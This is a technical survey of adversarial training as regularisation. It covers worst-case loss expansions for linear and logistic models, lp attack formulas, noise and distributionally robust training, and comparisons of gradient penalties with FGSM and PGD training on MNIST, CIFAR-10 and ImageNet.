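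*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) measures how far a model's predictions depend on a few input features. In logistic regression on two tabular datasets, ℓ1 weight decay increased this dependence almost as much as ℓ∞ adversarial training did. In convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, weight decay had a much weaker effect than adversarial training at the same clean accuracy.

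The gradient of the worst-case loss shows why adversarial training removes weak features from a linear model. One step of gradient descent moves the weight wᵢ in proportion to

σ(ε‖w‖₁ − m) · (y·xᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ))

A positive weight therefore keeps growing only if y·xᵢ, averaged over the examples with this weighting, is larger than ε. If feature i agrees with the label less strongly, its weight shrinks towards zero. Under weight decay, only the pull from the data is multiplied by σ(−m), and the shrinkage is a constant λ. As the classifier becomes more confident on the examples, the pull weakens but the shrinkage does not, so weight decay keeps the weights finite even on data that the classifier separates easily.

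### Linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number y by x·β, where β is a vector of coefficients. Its usual loss is the square of the residual r = y − x·β. An attacker with budget ε can move the prediction by up to ε‖β‖∗ in either direction and will choose the direction that enlarges the error. Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, state the result for any norm:

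worst-case loss = (|r| + ε‖β‖∗)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖β‖∗ + ε²‖β‖∗²

The input gradient of r² is −2rβ, whose dual norm is 2|r|‖β‖∗. The middle term is therefore exactly the gradient penalty, and the last term is the remainder. The loss is quadratic, so there are no higher-order terms.

The last term is larger than the middle one whenever |r| is below ε‖β‖∗/2, so the penalty formula becomes a worse approximation as the model fits better. With ‖β‖₁ = 20, a budget of 0.1 and a residual of 0.5, the worst-case loss is 6.25 and the penalised loss is 2.25. With a residual of zero, they are 4 and 0. FGSM also fails when the residual is exactly zero, because the gradient vanishes there, but it gets the right signs for any nonzero residual.

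The same thing happens on average over a population. For Gaussian data, an ℓ2 budget and half the squared error as the loss, *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) gives the average worst-case loss in terms of the average clean loss R:

R + ε·√(2/π)·‖β‖₂·√(2R) + (ε²/2)·‖β‖₂²

As R goes to zero the middle term disappears, and the last one stays.

### When adversarial training fits the data exactly

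The missing term matters most when a model has more coefficients than training examples. Many coefficient vectors, called interpolators, then fit every example exactly. Their residuals are zero, so the gradient penalty is zero at every budget, whether their coefficients are small or huge. But their worst-case loss is ε²‖β‖∗², which favours small coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) prove that, when the training inputs are linearly independent, the interpolator with the smallest dual norm has the lowest average worst-case loss of any coefficient vector if and only if the budget ε is at or below a positive threshold. Let X be the matrix with one training input per row, and let the vector y now hold all n outputs. The threshold is 1/(n‖a‖∞), where a is the vector that maximises a·y subject to ‖Xᵀa‖ ≤ 1. Setting every coefficient to zero is optimal if and only if ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁.

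The standard ways of shrinking coefficients are ridge regression, which adds λ‖β‖₂² to the mean squared error, and the lasso, which adds λ‖β‖₁. A single training example with x = 1 and y = 1 shows how adversarial training differs from them.

| Objective for one example | Best β |
|---|---|
| Worst-case loss, (\|1 − β\| + ε\|β\|)² | 1 if ε < 1, and 0 if ε > 1 |
| Gradient penalty, (1 − β)² + 2ε\|β\|\|1 − β\| | 1 for every ε |
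| Ridge, (1 − β)² + λβ² | 1/(1 + λ) |
| Lasso, (1 − β)² + λ\|β\| | 1 − λ/2 up to λ = 2, then 0 |

At a budget of 2, the gradient penalty still selects β = 1. The attacker can then raise the loss to 4, while predicting zero would have kept the loss at 1.

Adversarial training jumps from a perfect fit to no fit as the budget ε passes 1, whereas ridge and lasso fit the example perfectly only in the limit λ → 0. The square root of the worst-case loss, |1 − β| + ε|β|, is piecewise linear with a corner at β = 1, and the minimum stays at that corner while ε < 1. The squared error in ridge and lasso has zero slope at β = 1, so any penalty with λ > 0 moves the minimum towards zero. Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) use a one-example case to explain their simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, in which adversarial training suddenly began to fit the data at the theorem's threshold, while ridge and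 lasso approached a perfect fit gradually.

This behavior seems to depend on the corner. The square-root lasso uses the square root of the mean squared error, which also has a corner at a perfect fit. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) proves that the square-root lasso also selects the smallest interpolator below a positive threshold, which is usually higher.

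### When it resembles lasso or ridge

Between the two extremes, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget can give the same solutions as the lasso, and with an ℓ2 budget the same as ridge. The expansion shows when. Suppose that all outputs are positive, that each input feature averages zero over the training set, and that the coefficients are small enough for no prediction to exceed its target. Every residual is then positive, so the average of |r| is the average output ȳ, whatever the coefficients. The average worst-case loss becomes

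mean squared error + 2εȳ‖β‖∗ + ε²‖β‖∗²

The added terms depend on the coefficients only through their norm and increase with it. With the ℓ1 norm, the solution is therefore also a lasso solution, with λ = 2ε(ȳ + ε‖β‖₁) evaluated at that solution. The same argument with the ℓ2 norm gives ridge regression.

These conditions are rather artificial, because the residuals can all be positive only if the model has no intercept and so cannot fit the average output. Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) argue that the resemblance holds approximately without these conditions when there are many examples and the features are distributed symmetrically around zero. They varied the strength of each method on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, and the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training produced nearly indistinguishable coefficients. Ridge and ℓ2 adversarial training also matched closely,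 except that ℓ2 training sets every coefficient to exactly zero when the budget is large enough, which ridge does not do.

The standard guarantee for the lasso's prediction error requires λ to grow in proportion to the noise in the outputs, which is usually unknown. The corresponding guarantee for ℓ∞ adversarial training requires ε > 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁, where e is the vector of noise values. Doubling the noise doubles the numerator and the denominator, so ε can be chosen without knowing the noise level. Intuitively, the penalty adjusts to the noise because the middle term of the expansion multiplies the coefficient norm by the average absolute residual, which grows with the noise.

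Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) set the budget by such a rule and compared the adversarially trained model with a cross-validated lasso on seven real datasets. When they attacked the test inputs with a budget of 0.2, the adversarially trained model explained more of the variance on all seven. The gap was smallest on diamond prices, where its R² was 0.64 and the lasso's was 0.61, and largest on the ages of abalone, where its R² was 0.18 and the lasso's was −0.37, which is worse than predicting the average. Part of the gap may come from the choice of λ, because cross-validation tunes the lasso for clean inputs.

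### More than one output

The closed form for regression seems to contradict Lyu and colleagues, who wrote in 2015 that even for linear regression the exact worst case is not easy to find. Their problem is to maximise ‖t − Θ(x + δ)‖, where t is the desired output and Θ is a weight matrix, which suggests a model with several outputs, although they do not say so. With one output, Θ has a single row and the maximum is |r| + ε‖Θ‖∗, as above.

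With several outputs, the worst case is hard to compute, at least for an ℓ∞ budget. A perturbation that enlarges one error may shrink another, so the attacker has to trade them off. Take any graph, and let Θ have one column per node and one row per edge, with +1 and −1 at the edge's two ends. Suppose the model fits x perfectly, and measure the error in the ℓ2 norm. The worst perturbation sets each coordinate to +ε or −ε, which divides the nodes into two groups. An edge between the groups contributes 4ε² to the squared error, and an edge within a group contributes nothing. Finding the worst case therefore means dividing the nodes so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. This is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

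Lyu and colleagues add that linearising the loss makes the training problem non-convex, which can happen even with one output and the squared loss. In the one-example table, the penalised loss has second derivative 2 − 4ε between β = 0 and β = 1, so it curves downwards there once ε exceeds one half. The exact worst-case loss is convex for every ε because it is a maximum of convex functions of β. For a single output, the linear approximation therefore makes an easy training problem harder.

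Classifiers with three or more classes have the same conflict between outputs. If one rival class has weights (1, 1) relative to the true class and another has (−1, −1), raising the first rival's score by 2ε lowers the second's by the same amount, so the worst case can't be described by a single subtraction from a margin. Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) leave the multi-class version of their exact method to future work.

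## Other norms, random noise and distributional robustness

FGSM training uses the sign step as its attack, which corresponds to a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. Measuring the perturbation budget in a different norm changes both the attack and the penalty. Other variants replace the attacker with random noise, or let a single attacker spread one budget over the whole training set.

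### One formula for every ℓp budget

Lyu and colleagues solve the linearised attack for any p between 1 and ∞. The best perturbation has coordinates

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and it gains ε‖g‖_q, the usual dual-norm penalty. The exponent 1/(p−1) controls how strongly the attack favours steep coordinates. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, so each coordinate moves in proportion to its slope. At p = 3 it is one half, so a coordinate with a quarter of the slope moves half as far. For the gradient (3, −1, 0.5) and a budget of 0.1, p = 3 gives the perturbation (0.093, −0.053, 0.038) and a gain of 0.35, between the 0.32 of the ℓ2 attack and the 0.45 of FGSM.

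As p grows, the exponent falls to zero, every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε, and the formula becomes FGSM. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the whole budget goes to the steepest coordinate. The paper's printed formula for this last case leaves out the absolute value and the sign. For the gradient (−3, 1, 0.5), it would raise the second coordinate and gain 0.1, whereas the general formula correctly lowers the first and gains 0.3.

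Lyu and colleagues prefer p = 2 because they find the penalties for p = 1 and p = ∞ unnatural. The ℓ1 penalty, used for p = ∞, depends on the gradient's direction relative to the coordinate axes as well as its length. On MNIST, with 784 pixels, a gradient of ℓ2 length 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 1 if only one pixel contributes and 28 if all contribute equally. They expect this dependence on the axes to hurt most when preprocessing has made the data look Gaussian, with no preferred axes. The ℓ∞ penalty, used for p = 1, depends only on the gradient's largest entry in absolute value.

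These are reasons for thinking that the ℓ2 norm makes a good regulariser, and they have little to do with attackers. Against an ℓ∞ budget the ℓ1 norm is still the right measure, however unevenly it treats directions. (In trained networks the choice turns out to matter rather little.)

### Results from 2015

The experiments mostly measured accuracy on clean images. The table gives test errors for maxout networks, all trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

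| Network and data | No perturbation | p = ∞ | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.94% | 0.84% | 0.78% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10, 40,000 training images | 14.05% | not tested | 13.26% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10, 50,000 training images | 12.93% | not tested | 12.28% |

As far as Lyu and colleagues knew, 0.78% was then the best MNIST result for a network that ignores how the pixels are arranged and trains without extra, artificially altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues reported the 0.84%, and also reached 0.78% after changing the architecture and the rule for stopping training. An older kind of network with smooth sigmoid units reached 0.93% with the p = 2 perturbation and no dropout, slightly better than plain maxout with dropout.

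Lyu and colleagues conclude that p = 2 consistently beats FGSM, but the evidence is thin. The test set has 10,000 images, so the two methods differ by six images in the first row and two in the second. The budgets also differ. The p = 2 runs on MNIST used ε = 1, while the convolutional FGSM run used ε = 0.1, which gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 2.8 over 784 pixels.

The paper tests robustness by adding Gaussian noise to the test images rather than attacking them. At a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel, training with the p = 2 perturbation cut the fully connected MNIST network's error from 2.42% to 1.29%, and the convolutional network's from 20.17% to 14.36%. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference at that noise level (16.88% against 16.80%). The paper therefore gives good evidence that small adversarial perturbations worked as a regulariser in 2015, but no evidence about accuracy under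 attack.

### A second-order term with no curvature of its own

For p = 2, Lyu and colleagues also look at the next term of the expansion. With H for the Hessian of the loss in the input, the loss at the perturbed point is roughly

L + ε‖g‖₂ + ½ δ·(Hδ)

They then replace H with the outer product ggᵀ, whose entries are gᵢgⱼ. Since δ points along g and has length ε, the last term becomes (ε²/2)‖g‖₂².

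They justify the replacement with the Gauss–Newton approximation, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the input. Their lemma shows that when the loss is cross-entropy, the outputs are probabilities and each example has one correct class, the Gauss–Newton matrix is exactly ggᵀ. What the approximation omits is easy to find. Let P be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, so that L = −log P. Differentiating twice gives

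H = ggᵀ − (∇²P)/P

The replacement is therefore exact where P is linear in the input. Elsewhere, it drops the term containing ∇²P, the curvature of the probability.

That curvature is seldom negligible, because a probability has to level off near 0 and 1. In logistic regression, the true second derivative of the loss in the margin m is P(1 − P), which is eᵐ times the replacement, (1 − P)². The two agree at margin 0, but the true value is 20 times the replacement at margin 3 and one-twentieth of it at margin −3. In the earlier logistic example, the attack lowers the margin from 3 to 1 and raises the loss to 0.313. The linear estimate was 0.143, and the true second-order estimate was 0.234. With the replacement, the second-order estimate is 0.148, hardly better than the linear one.

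The replacement holds on average under a weaker condition. If, for a given input, each label occurs as often as the classifier predicts, the average of ∇²P/P over the labels is the sum of ∇²P over all the classes, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. So for a well-calibrated classifier, ggᵀ averages to the right matrix over the possible labels, though it may be far off for an example's actual label.

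Even so, the result adds no information about the curvature of the loss. ε‖g‖₂ + (ε²/2)‖g‖₂² depends only on the length of the gradient, so two losses with the same gradient get the same value even if one is linear and the other sharply curved. Lyu and colleagues partly concede this when they remark that, for a general norm, the second-order term seems to duplicate the first. They could have kept more of the curvature by applying Gauss–Newton to the class scores, before the last layer turns them into probabilities. In a ReLU network, the scores are linear in the input wherever the same units stay active, so the approximation would lose no curvature within such a region.

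### Random noise

The last step of their analysis replaces ggᵀ with H again. The squared length ‖g‖₂² is the trace of ggᵀ, the sum of its diagonal entries, so the second-order term becomes roughly (ε²/2) times the trace of H. Lyu and colleagues point out that this resembles the effect of training with Gaussian noise.

Suppose that a trainer adds random noise to the input, with mean zero and variance η² in each coordinate, independently. Averaged over the noise, the loss is

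L + (η²/2) · trace(H) + smaller terms

Random noise is as likely to raise the loss along the gradient as to lower it, so the linear term averages to zero and only the curvature term is left. The linear term remains under an adversarial attack because the attacker always picks the direction that raises the loss.

With the gradient again (3, −1, 0.5) and the Hessian 2I, moving each coordinate up or down by 0.1 at random gives eight possible perturbations. The curvature adds 0.03 to the loss in every case, while the linear part lies between −0.45 and 0.45 and averages zero. FGSM picks the perturbation with +0.45. The loss therefore rises by 0.03 on average under noise and by 0.48 under FGSM, a ratio of 16. Random noise is an even worse substitute for an attack when the perturbation is smaller. With steps of 0.01, the rises are 0.0003 and 0.0453, a ratio of 151.

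The classic analysis of noise is twenty years older than that of Lyu and colleagues. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked mainly with the squared error between a network's outputs and their targets. For one output f(x) with target t, the noise adds to the average error

(η²/2) · Σᵢ [ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + (f − t) · ∂²f/∂xᵢ² ]

Bishop prints an extra factor of one half on the second piece, but this doesn't change the conclusion. The second piece has no lower bound, so minimising this expression directly could drive it towards minus infinity. Bishop shows that the piece is negligible near the solution. The best network outputs the average target for each input, up to a correction of order η², so f − t averages out to order η² and the whole piece to order η⁴. The remaining piece is a penalty on the squared slopes of the network, a standard form known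 as Tikhonov regularisation. The argument assumes a large dataset and a network flexible enough to fit the average target for each input, though individual targets may still lie far from the output.

This is the same averaging that makes ggᵀ correct for a calibrated classifier. In Bishop's version for cross-entropy with a single output, the penalty is the squared slope divided by f(1 − f). For logistic regression, this equals P(1 − P)‖w‖₂², which is the exact trace of the Hessian.

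Noise and attack can both lead to a penalty on slopes, but noise gives a squared slope weighted by η², while the attack gives an unsquared gradient norm weighted by ε. For the resemblance that Lyu and colleagues found, the noise must match the attacker's second-order term, which requires a standard deviation of ε in every coordinate and therefore a typical length of ε√d. On MNIST, that is 28 times the length of the attack. If noise and attack have equal length, the noise term is d times smaller.

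They measured the same gap in a simple but real classifier, a weakly regularised softmax model, which extends logistic regression to ten classes. They moved correctly classified MNIST images along the gradient until the model misclassified them, which took a perturbation of average length 0.27. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 per pixel has about the same length, 0.28, but it raised the error rate by only 0.07 percentage points. Noise ten times as strong raised it from 6.0% to 12.0%.

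From such figures they conclude that the worry about adversarial examples is "somewhat over cautious", since harmful perturbations rarely arise by chance. This is fair for accidental noise, but an attacker who can compute the gradient does not need to rely on chance.

### Robust optimisation and penalties on the data gradient

In the same year, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived single-step training from robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that stay good for every value the uncertain data might take. They surround each training input with an uncertainty set of inputs that might have occurred instead, and minimise the sum of the largest loss in each set. When the sets are norm balls, this is the usual worst-case objective, and linearising the loss turns it into single-step training on perturbed inputs alone.

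The update is not new, but the uncertainty set can be any set over which a linear function is easy to maximise, not only a norm ball. For example, if an attacker can change only the pixels in one corner of an image, each by at most ε, the penalty is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient over those pixels.

Ororbia and colleagues work in the opposite direction, deriving the attack from the penalty. They start with any penalty function of the data gradient (their name for the input gradient) and use its derivative as the direction of the perturbation. Their finite-difference update then trains on the penalty.

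They use this to show that several early methods are the same update with different weights: the clean-and-perturbed mix of Goodfellow and colleagues, Arild Nøkland's training on perturbed inputs alone, the method of Lyu and colleagues, and the constrained objectives that Takeru Miyato's and Ruitong Huang's groups proposed in 2015. Gu and Rigazio (2014) had penalised each layer's derivative with respect to its own input, which only approximates a penalty on the whole network's derivative.

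The scheme of Ororbia and colleagues poorly fits one of the cases they include, the 2013 work that introduced adversarial examples and added them to the training data. According to Shaham and colleagues, that work found its examples with an iterative optimiser that aimed for a chosen wrong label. The resulting perturbation need not point along the derivative of any penalty at the clean input.

The penalty can apply to a different loss from the one the network minimises, so the framework also covers networks with two tasks. Ororbia and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and gave some of them the extra task of predicting how far an image had been rotated. The gradient penalties beat ordinary weight decay on both clean and perturbed digits, and combining them with the rotation task gave the most robust networks. The perturbed digits came from single gradient steps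 like those used in training, so the tests don't measure robustness to stronger attacks.

### One budget for the whole dataset

In all these methods each example has its own budget. Shaham and colleagues mention an older result on linear regression in which the attacker has a single budget for the entire dataset, and so can leave some examples unchanged and perturb others more. Let X hold one training input per row, and let the attacker add to it any matrix whose squared entries sum to at most γ². The worst case of ‖y − Xβ‖₂ is then exactly ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + γ‖β‖₂.

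Distributionally robust optimisation extends this idea to any loss. It minimises the largest average loss over all data distributions within a small Wasserstein distance ρ of the training data. This distance measures how far the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. If example i moves by a distance sᵢ, the Wasserstein distance of order k is the smallest possible k-th root of the average of sᵢᵏ over all ways of moving the data, and the distance of order ∞ is the smallest possible value of the largest sᵢ.

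Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, show that for small ρ this worst case is

average clean loss + ρ · (average of ‖gᵢ‖∗ᵗ)^(1/t), where 1/k + 1/t = 1

with an error that shrinks faster than ρ. Here gᵢ is the input gradient at example i, provided that changing a label has infinite cost, which keeps the labels fixed. Order ∞ gives t = 1, and the penalty is the plain mean of the dual norms, as in adversarial training. In that case Gao and colleagues prove more. An order-∞ attacker can move each example anywhere within distance ρ, independently of the others, so the worst case is the adversarial training objective itself, at every radius.

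With order 2, t is also 2, and the penalty is the root mean square of the dual norms. The difference appears whenever examples have different gradient norms, such as 1 and 7 with a radius of 0.1.

| Order | Limit on the two steps | Best steps | Rise in average loss | Aggregate of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | each at most 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.4 | mean, 4 |
| 2 | root mean square at most 0.1 | 0.02 and 0.14 | 0.5 | root mean square, 5 |
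| 1 | mean at most 0.1 | 0 and 0.2 | 0.7 | maximum, 7 |

The order-2 attacker does best by moving each example in proportion to its gradient norm. Lowering the steep example's norm by a small amount reduces the root mean square by 0.7 of that amount, while the same change to the flat example reduces it by 0.1. Either change reduces the mean by 0.5 of that amount. The order-2 penalty therefore concentrates on the steepest examples, as the squared gradient penalty does.

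The radius of an order-2 attacker doesn't limit how far any one example moves. If 999 examples have gradient norm 1 and one has norm 100, the attacker moves that one by about 30ρ, and the linear approximation has to hold over the whole distance. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) bounds the order-2 error by ρ² times the Lipschitz constant of the input gradient, but that constant has to hold everywhere, and ReLU networks don't have one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2022), a later version of the 2017 paper, extends the result to a broad class of losses with kinks, for every order above 1.

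According to the 2022 version, the equivalence with a gradient penalty may fail at order 1. An order-1 attacker can move a tiny share of an example's probability mass very far away, so the attack's effect depends on the steepest average slope of the loss from an example to any other point, however distant. The 7 in the table is right only if no such slope is steeper.

For logistic regression, the 2017 version proves that the order-1 worst case is exactly the clean loss plus ρ‖w‖∗, at any radius. With distances in the ℓ∞ norm, the added term is ℓ1 weight decay with coefficient ρ. For the example with margin 3, ‖w‖₁ = 20 and a budget of 0.1, the order-1 worst case is 2.049, compared with 0.313 for ordinary adversarial training. The attacker can get close to 2.049 by moving 1% of the example's probability mass by 10 in every coordinate. That share's margin drops to −197 and its loss rises to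 197, which adds 1.97 to the average loss. Moving a smaller share further brings the increase closer to 2.

Goodfellow and colleagues called weight decay more "worst case" than adversarial training. They were right in a fairly literal sense, because weight decay guards against an attacker who can move a vanishing share of the data arbitrarily far. Such an attack is impossible on images, because pixel values are bounded. The 2022 version lists unbounded data among the restrictive assumptions behind earlier order-1 results.

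The order can also change which solution is selected. Fonseca and Junca (2025), in *Scenario-based Regularization*, built a one-dimensional problem with two equally good solutions, where orders 1 and 2 tend to lead to different ones. On new data the average losses were about the same, but the order-2 solution had larger extreme losses. They designed the problem to produce this difference, so it doesn't show how often the order matters in practice. They propose choosing directly which examples' gradients to penalise, for instance those from past financial crises when selecting a portfolio.

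Distributional robustness also gives a reason to penalise the input gradient when there is no attacker. A training set is a random sample, so it differs from the population, and the radius can cover that difference. Gao proves, under suitable conditions and for orders between 1 and 2, that with n examples a radius of about 1/√n is enough for the worst-case loss to bound the loss on new data, up to a term of about 1/n. This radius shrinks as the trainer collects more data but an attacker's budget does not, so a penalty weight that suits generalisation may be far too small for security.

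## Do the two kinds of training produce the same networks?

The derivation compares two losses at the same parameters, so it doesn't show whether training on each loss for thousands of updates produces similar networks. Lyu and colleagues discussed the link between attacks and penalties in 2015. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues noted with some surprise that this earlier work never compared the two in an experiment, and they ran the comparison themselves in 2019. Even two runs of the same method end with different weights if they start from different random numbers, so the comparison has to be about how the networks behave.

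### One architecture, several training methods

The test used convolutional networks of a single design on CIFAR-10. Each had six convolutional layers with 64 channels, batch normalisation (which rescales the values in each layer) and ReLU, followed by one linear layer. Only the training method and its strength ε varied:

- the clean loss plus a penalty of (ε/2)‖g‖₁ or (ε/2)‖g‖₂;
- an equal mix of the clean loss and the loss after a single-step attack of size ε, under an ℓ∞ or an ℓ2 budget;
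- adversarial training with a seven-step PGD attack from a random starting point;
- a cross-Lipschitz penalty, which acts on the differences between the gradients of the class scores.

Each point on a plot represented one trained network, and each curve represented one training method. Three plots showed how training strength affected the average norm of the input gradient, the accuracy on clean images, and the vulnerability, meaning the share of images whose predicted class an attack could change. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues rescaled ℓ2 and ℓ∞ strengths by √d (about 55 for CIFAR-10) to put them on one axis, because moving all d input coordinates by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d.

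In all three plots, the results for each gradient penalty nearly coincided with those for its matching single-step attack. This is good evidence because ε is a distance in input space for the attack, but sets a weight in the training loss for the penalty. Proposition 3 predicts that a weight of ε/2 has the same effect as an attack of size ε in an equal mix. Two unrelated regularisers of similar quality might offer the same trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability, but there would be no reason for them to reach the same point at the same ε.

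A further plot showed that the gradient penalties and all the kinds of adversarial training offered equivalent trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability. The PGD curve lay close to the others, so its seven steps with fresh gradients made little difference in these networks, even though they could have exploited curvature that a single step misses. The cross-Lipschitz penalty did clearly worse at high strengths, so the equivalence doesn't extend to every method that flattens a network.

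Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tried backpropagating through the perturbation and found no significant difference apart from the longer computation. This supports the derivation less than it seems to. If the variant used the sign step, as its name in the paper suggests, the updates with and without this backpropagation were identical, because the sign function's derivative is zero.

### Why the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties behaved alike

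The ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties gave almost the same curves after the rescaling, which surprised Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. They explain that if the coordinates of the input gradient behave like uncorrelated random numbers with mean zero and equal variance, the two norms are nearly proportional in high dimensions, so lowering one lowers the other by about the same percentage. For normally distributed coordinates, ‖g‖₁ is about √(2d/π) times ‖g‖₂, or 44 times on CIFAR-10.

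The two penalties are also similar in size under this assumption. At matching strengths, the ℓ2 penalty's weight on ‖g‖₂ is 55 times the ℓ1 penalty's weight on ‖g‖₁. But ‖g‖₁ is about 44 times ‖g‖₂, so the ℓ2 penalty is only about a quarter larger.

They tested the explanation by plotting the average ℓ1 norm of each network's input gradients against the average ℓ2 norm. The points fell almost on a straight line, with the same slope for every training method. Lyu and colleagues had worried that the ℓ1 norm depends on the coordinate axes, but the gradients of these networks were spread widely enough that this dependence disappeared from the averages.

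### What an attack of 1.3/255 can test

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured each network's vulnerability by attacking it with PGD at a fixed budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, which is about 1.3/255, or a sixth of the usual 8/255. They used this budget only for evaluation and varied the training strengths from network to network.

The plots of gradient norm and accuracy use only clean images, so the evaluation budget doesn't affect them. They show that the two methods produce similar slopes and similar accuracy at the clean inputs, even when training was strong. The vulnerability plot extends the comparison to perturbations of 1.3/255. None of the plots shows how the networks compare at 8/255, whatever the training strength, because two networks with the same slope at a clean input may curve differently farther from it. For example, if the remainder grows with the square of the budget and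 adds 5% to the linear term at 1.3/255, it adds 31% at 8/255.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is largely a first-order effect. Their main evidence is that a network's average gradient norm was closely related to its vulnerability, and that this relation was the same for every training method. Changing the attack changed the level of vulnerability considerably but hardly altered the shape of the relation. This shows that the gradient norm ranks networks well, but not that the remainder is small, because a remainder that was always as large as the linear term would leave the ranking intact.

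Their own later measurements suggest something similar. In networks trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the average gradient norm at the clean input was only about half its value in the surrounding region, so the loss rose about twice as much under attack as the penalty formula predicts. They suggest that this is why multi-step training works better than single-step training in practice. The attack changed each pixel value by only 0.08% of the range, but an enlarged image has 64 times as many values, so the attack's ℓ2 length was close to that of the attacks in the main test.

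### A squared penalty at 2/255 and 8/255

Finlay and Oberman tested larger budgets in the same year. They trained a ResNeXt-34, a deeper ReLU network, on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the squared ℓ1 norm, which they computed by finite differences. For comparison, they trained the same architecture with seven-step PGD at two budgets. They attacked 1,000 images with four methods, one of which uses no gradients, and kept the result of the most successful attack on each image. The table gives accuracies in per cent, converted from their error rates.

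| Training | Clean | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 |
| PGD, budget 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 |

The stronger penalty comes within 1.7 points of the best PGD network at 2/255 but falls 12.7 points short at 8/255. (Finlay and Oberman put the shortfall at about 5%, which fits only the comparison with the network that they trained at 2/255.)

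The weaker penalty and PGD training at 2/255 give nearly the same clean accuracy, but the penalised network is 8 points worse under the small attack and 16 points worse under the large one, so the networks differ in more than strength. This disagrees with the shared trade-off in the 2019 test. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement, including the architecture, the square in the penalty and the larger evaluation budgets. Part of the gap may also come from the advantage of PGD training's seven steps over a single step.

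Finlay and Oberman also derive a condition that explains why a small gradient isn't enough. They measure the margin as the correct class's output minus the largest other output. No perturbation of size ε can change the prediction if the margin is larger than

ε‖g‖∗ + ω(ε)

where g is now the gradient of the margin and ω(ε) is again the largest error of the linear approximation. A gradient penalty acts directly on the first term only. They expected their finite-difference step to reduce the second as well, but it has an ℓ2 length of only 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading it evenly over the 3,072 values of an image moves each by about one-twentieth of a pixel level. An attack of 8/255 reaches about 170 times as far.

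The second term is also hard to measure. Estimates of ω(ε) from sampling gave an upper bound of 55.3% on the share of images where an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could cause errors in the more strongly penalised network. Actual attacks caused errors on 58.7%, so the sampling must have missed some of the curvature.

FGSM training and a penalty at the clean input differ even more clearly at a much larger budget. *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* used a budget of 0.3 of the pixel range on MNIST, sixty times the evaluation budget of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. Under an FGSM attack, three network designs reached at best 46%, 6% and 30% accuracy when trained with the penalty, and 96%, 99% and 96% when trained with FGSM. This is weak evidence about whether the two methods are equivalent, because the penalty acted on the gradients of the class outputs rather than on the gradient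 of the loss. The test also favours the networks that trained on the same attack.

### A transformer on ImageNet

Gradient penalties long had a reputation for working poorly on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, challenged it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a Swin Transformer, a recent kind of image network with smooth activation functions, and trained it on

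0.8 · L + 1.2 · ε‖g‖₁, with ε = 4/255

using exact double backpropagation. They compared it with three-step PGD training at 4/255. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks that includes one without gradients.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| PGD, three steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

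The gap grows from 0.4 points to 1.2 when the budget doubles, and to 4.5 when it doubles again. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that the two smaller gaps may be too favourable to the penalty, because PGD training at a smaller budget might have done better in those two cases. In their 100-step PGD attacks with budgets up to 32/255, the gap stayed below 10 points.

To first order, training only on perturbed inputs at 4/255 corresponds to equal weights on L and ε‖g‖₁. Here the penalty has 1.5 times the weight of the loss, which corresponds to a budget of 6/255. Raising the ratio to 2.3, or about 9/255, increased accuracy under the 4/255 attack to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy to 76.3%. Even with more than twice the weight given by the first-order formula, the penalised network was still 3.6 points less accurate under attack than the adversarially trained one. At this budget, a heavier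 penalty only partly compensates for the curvature it leaves out.

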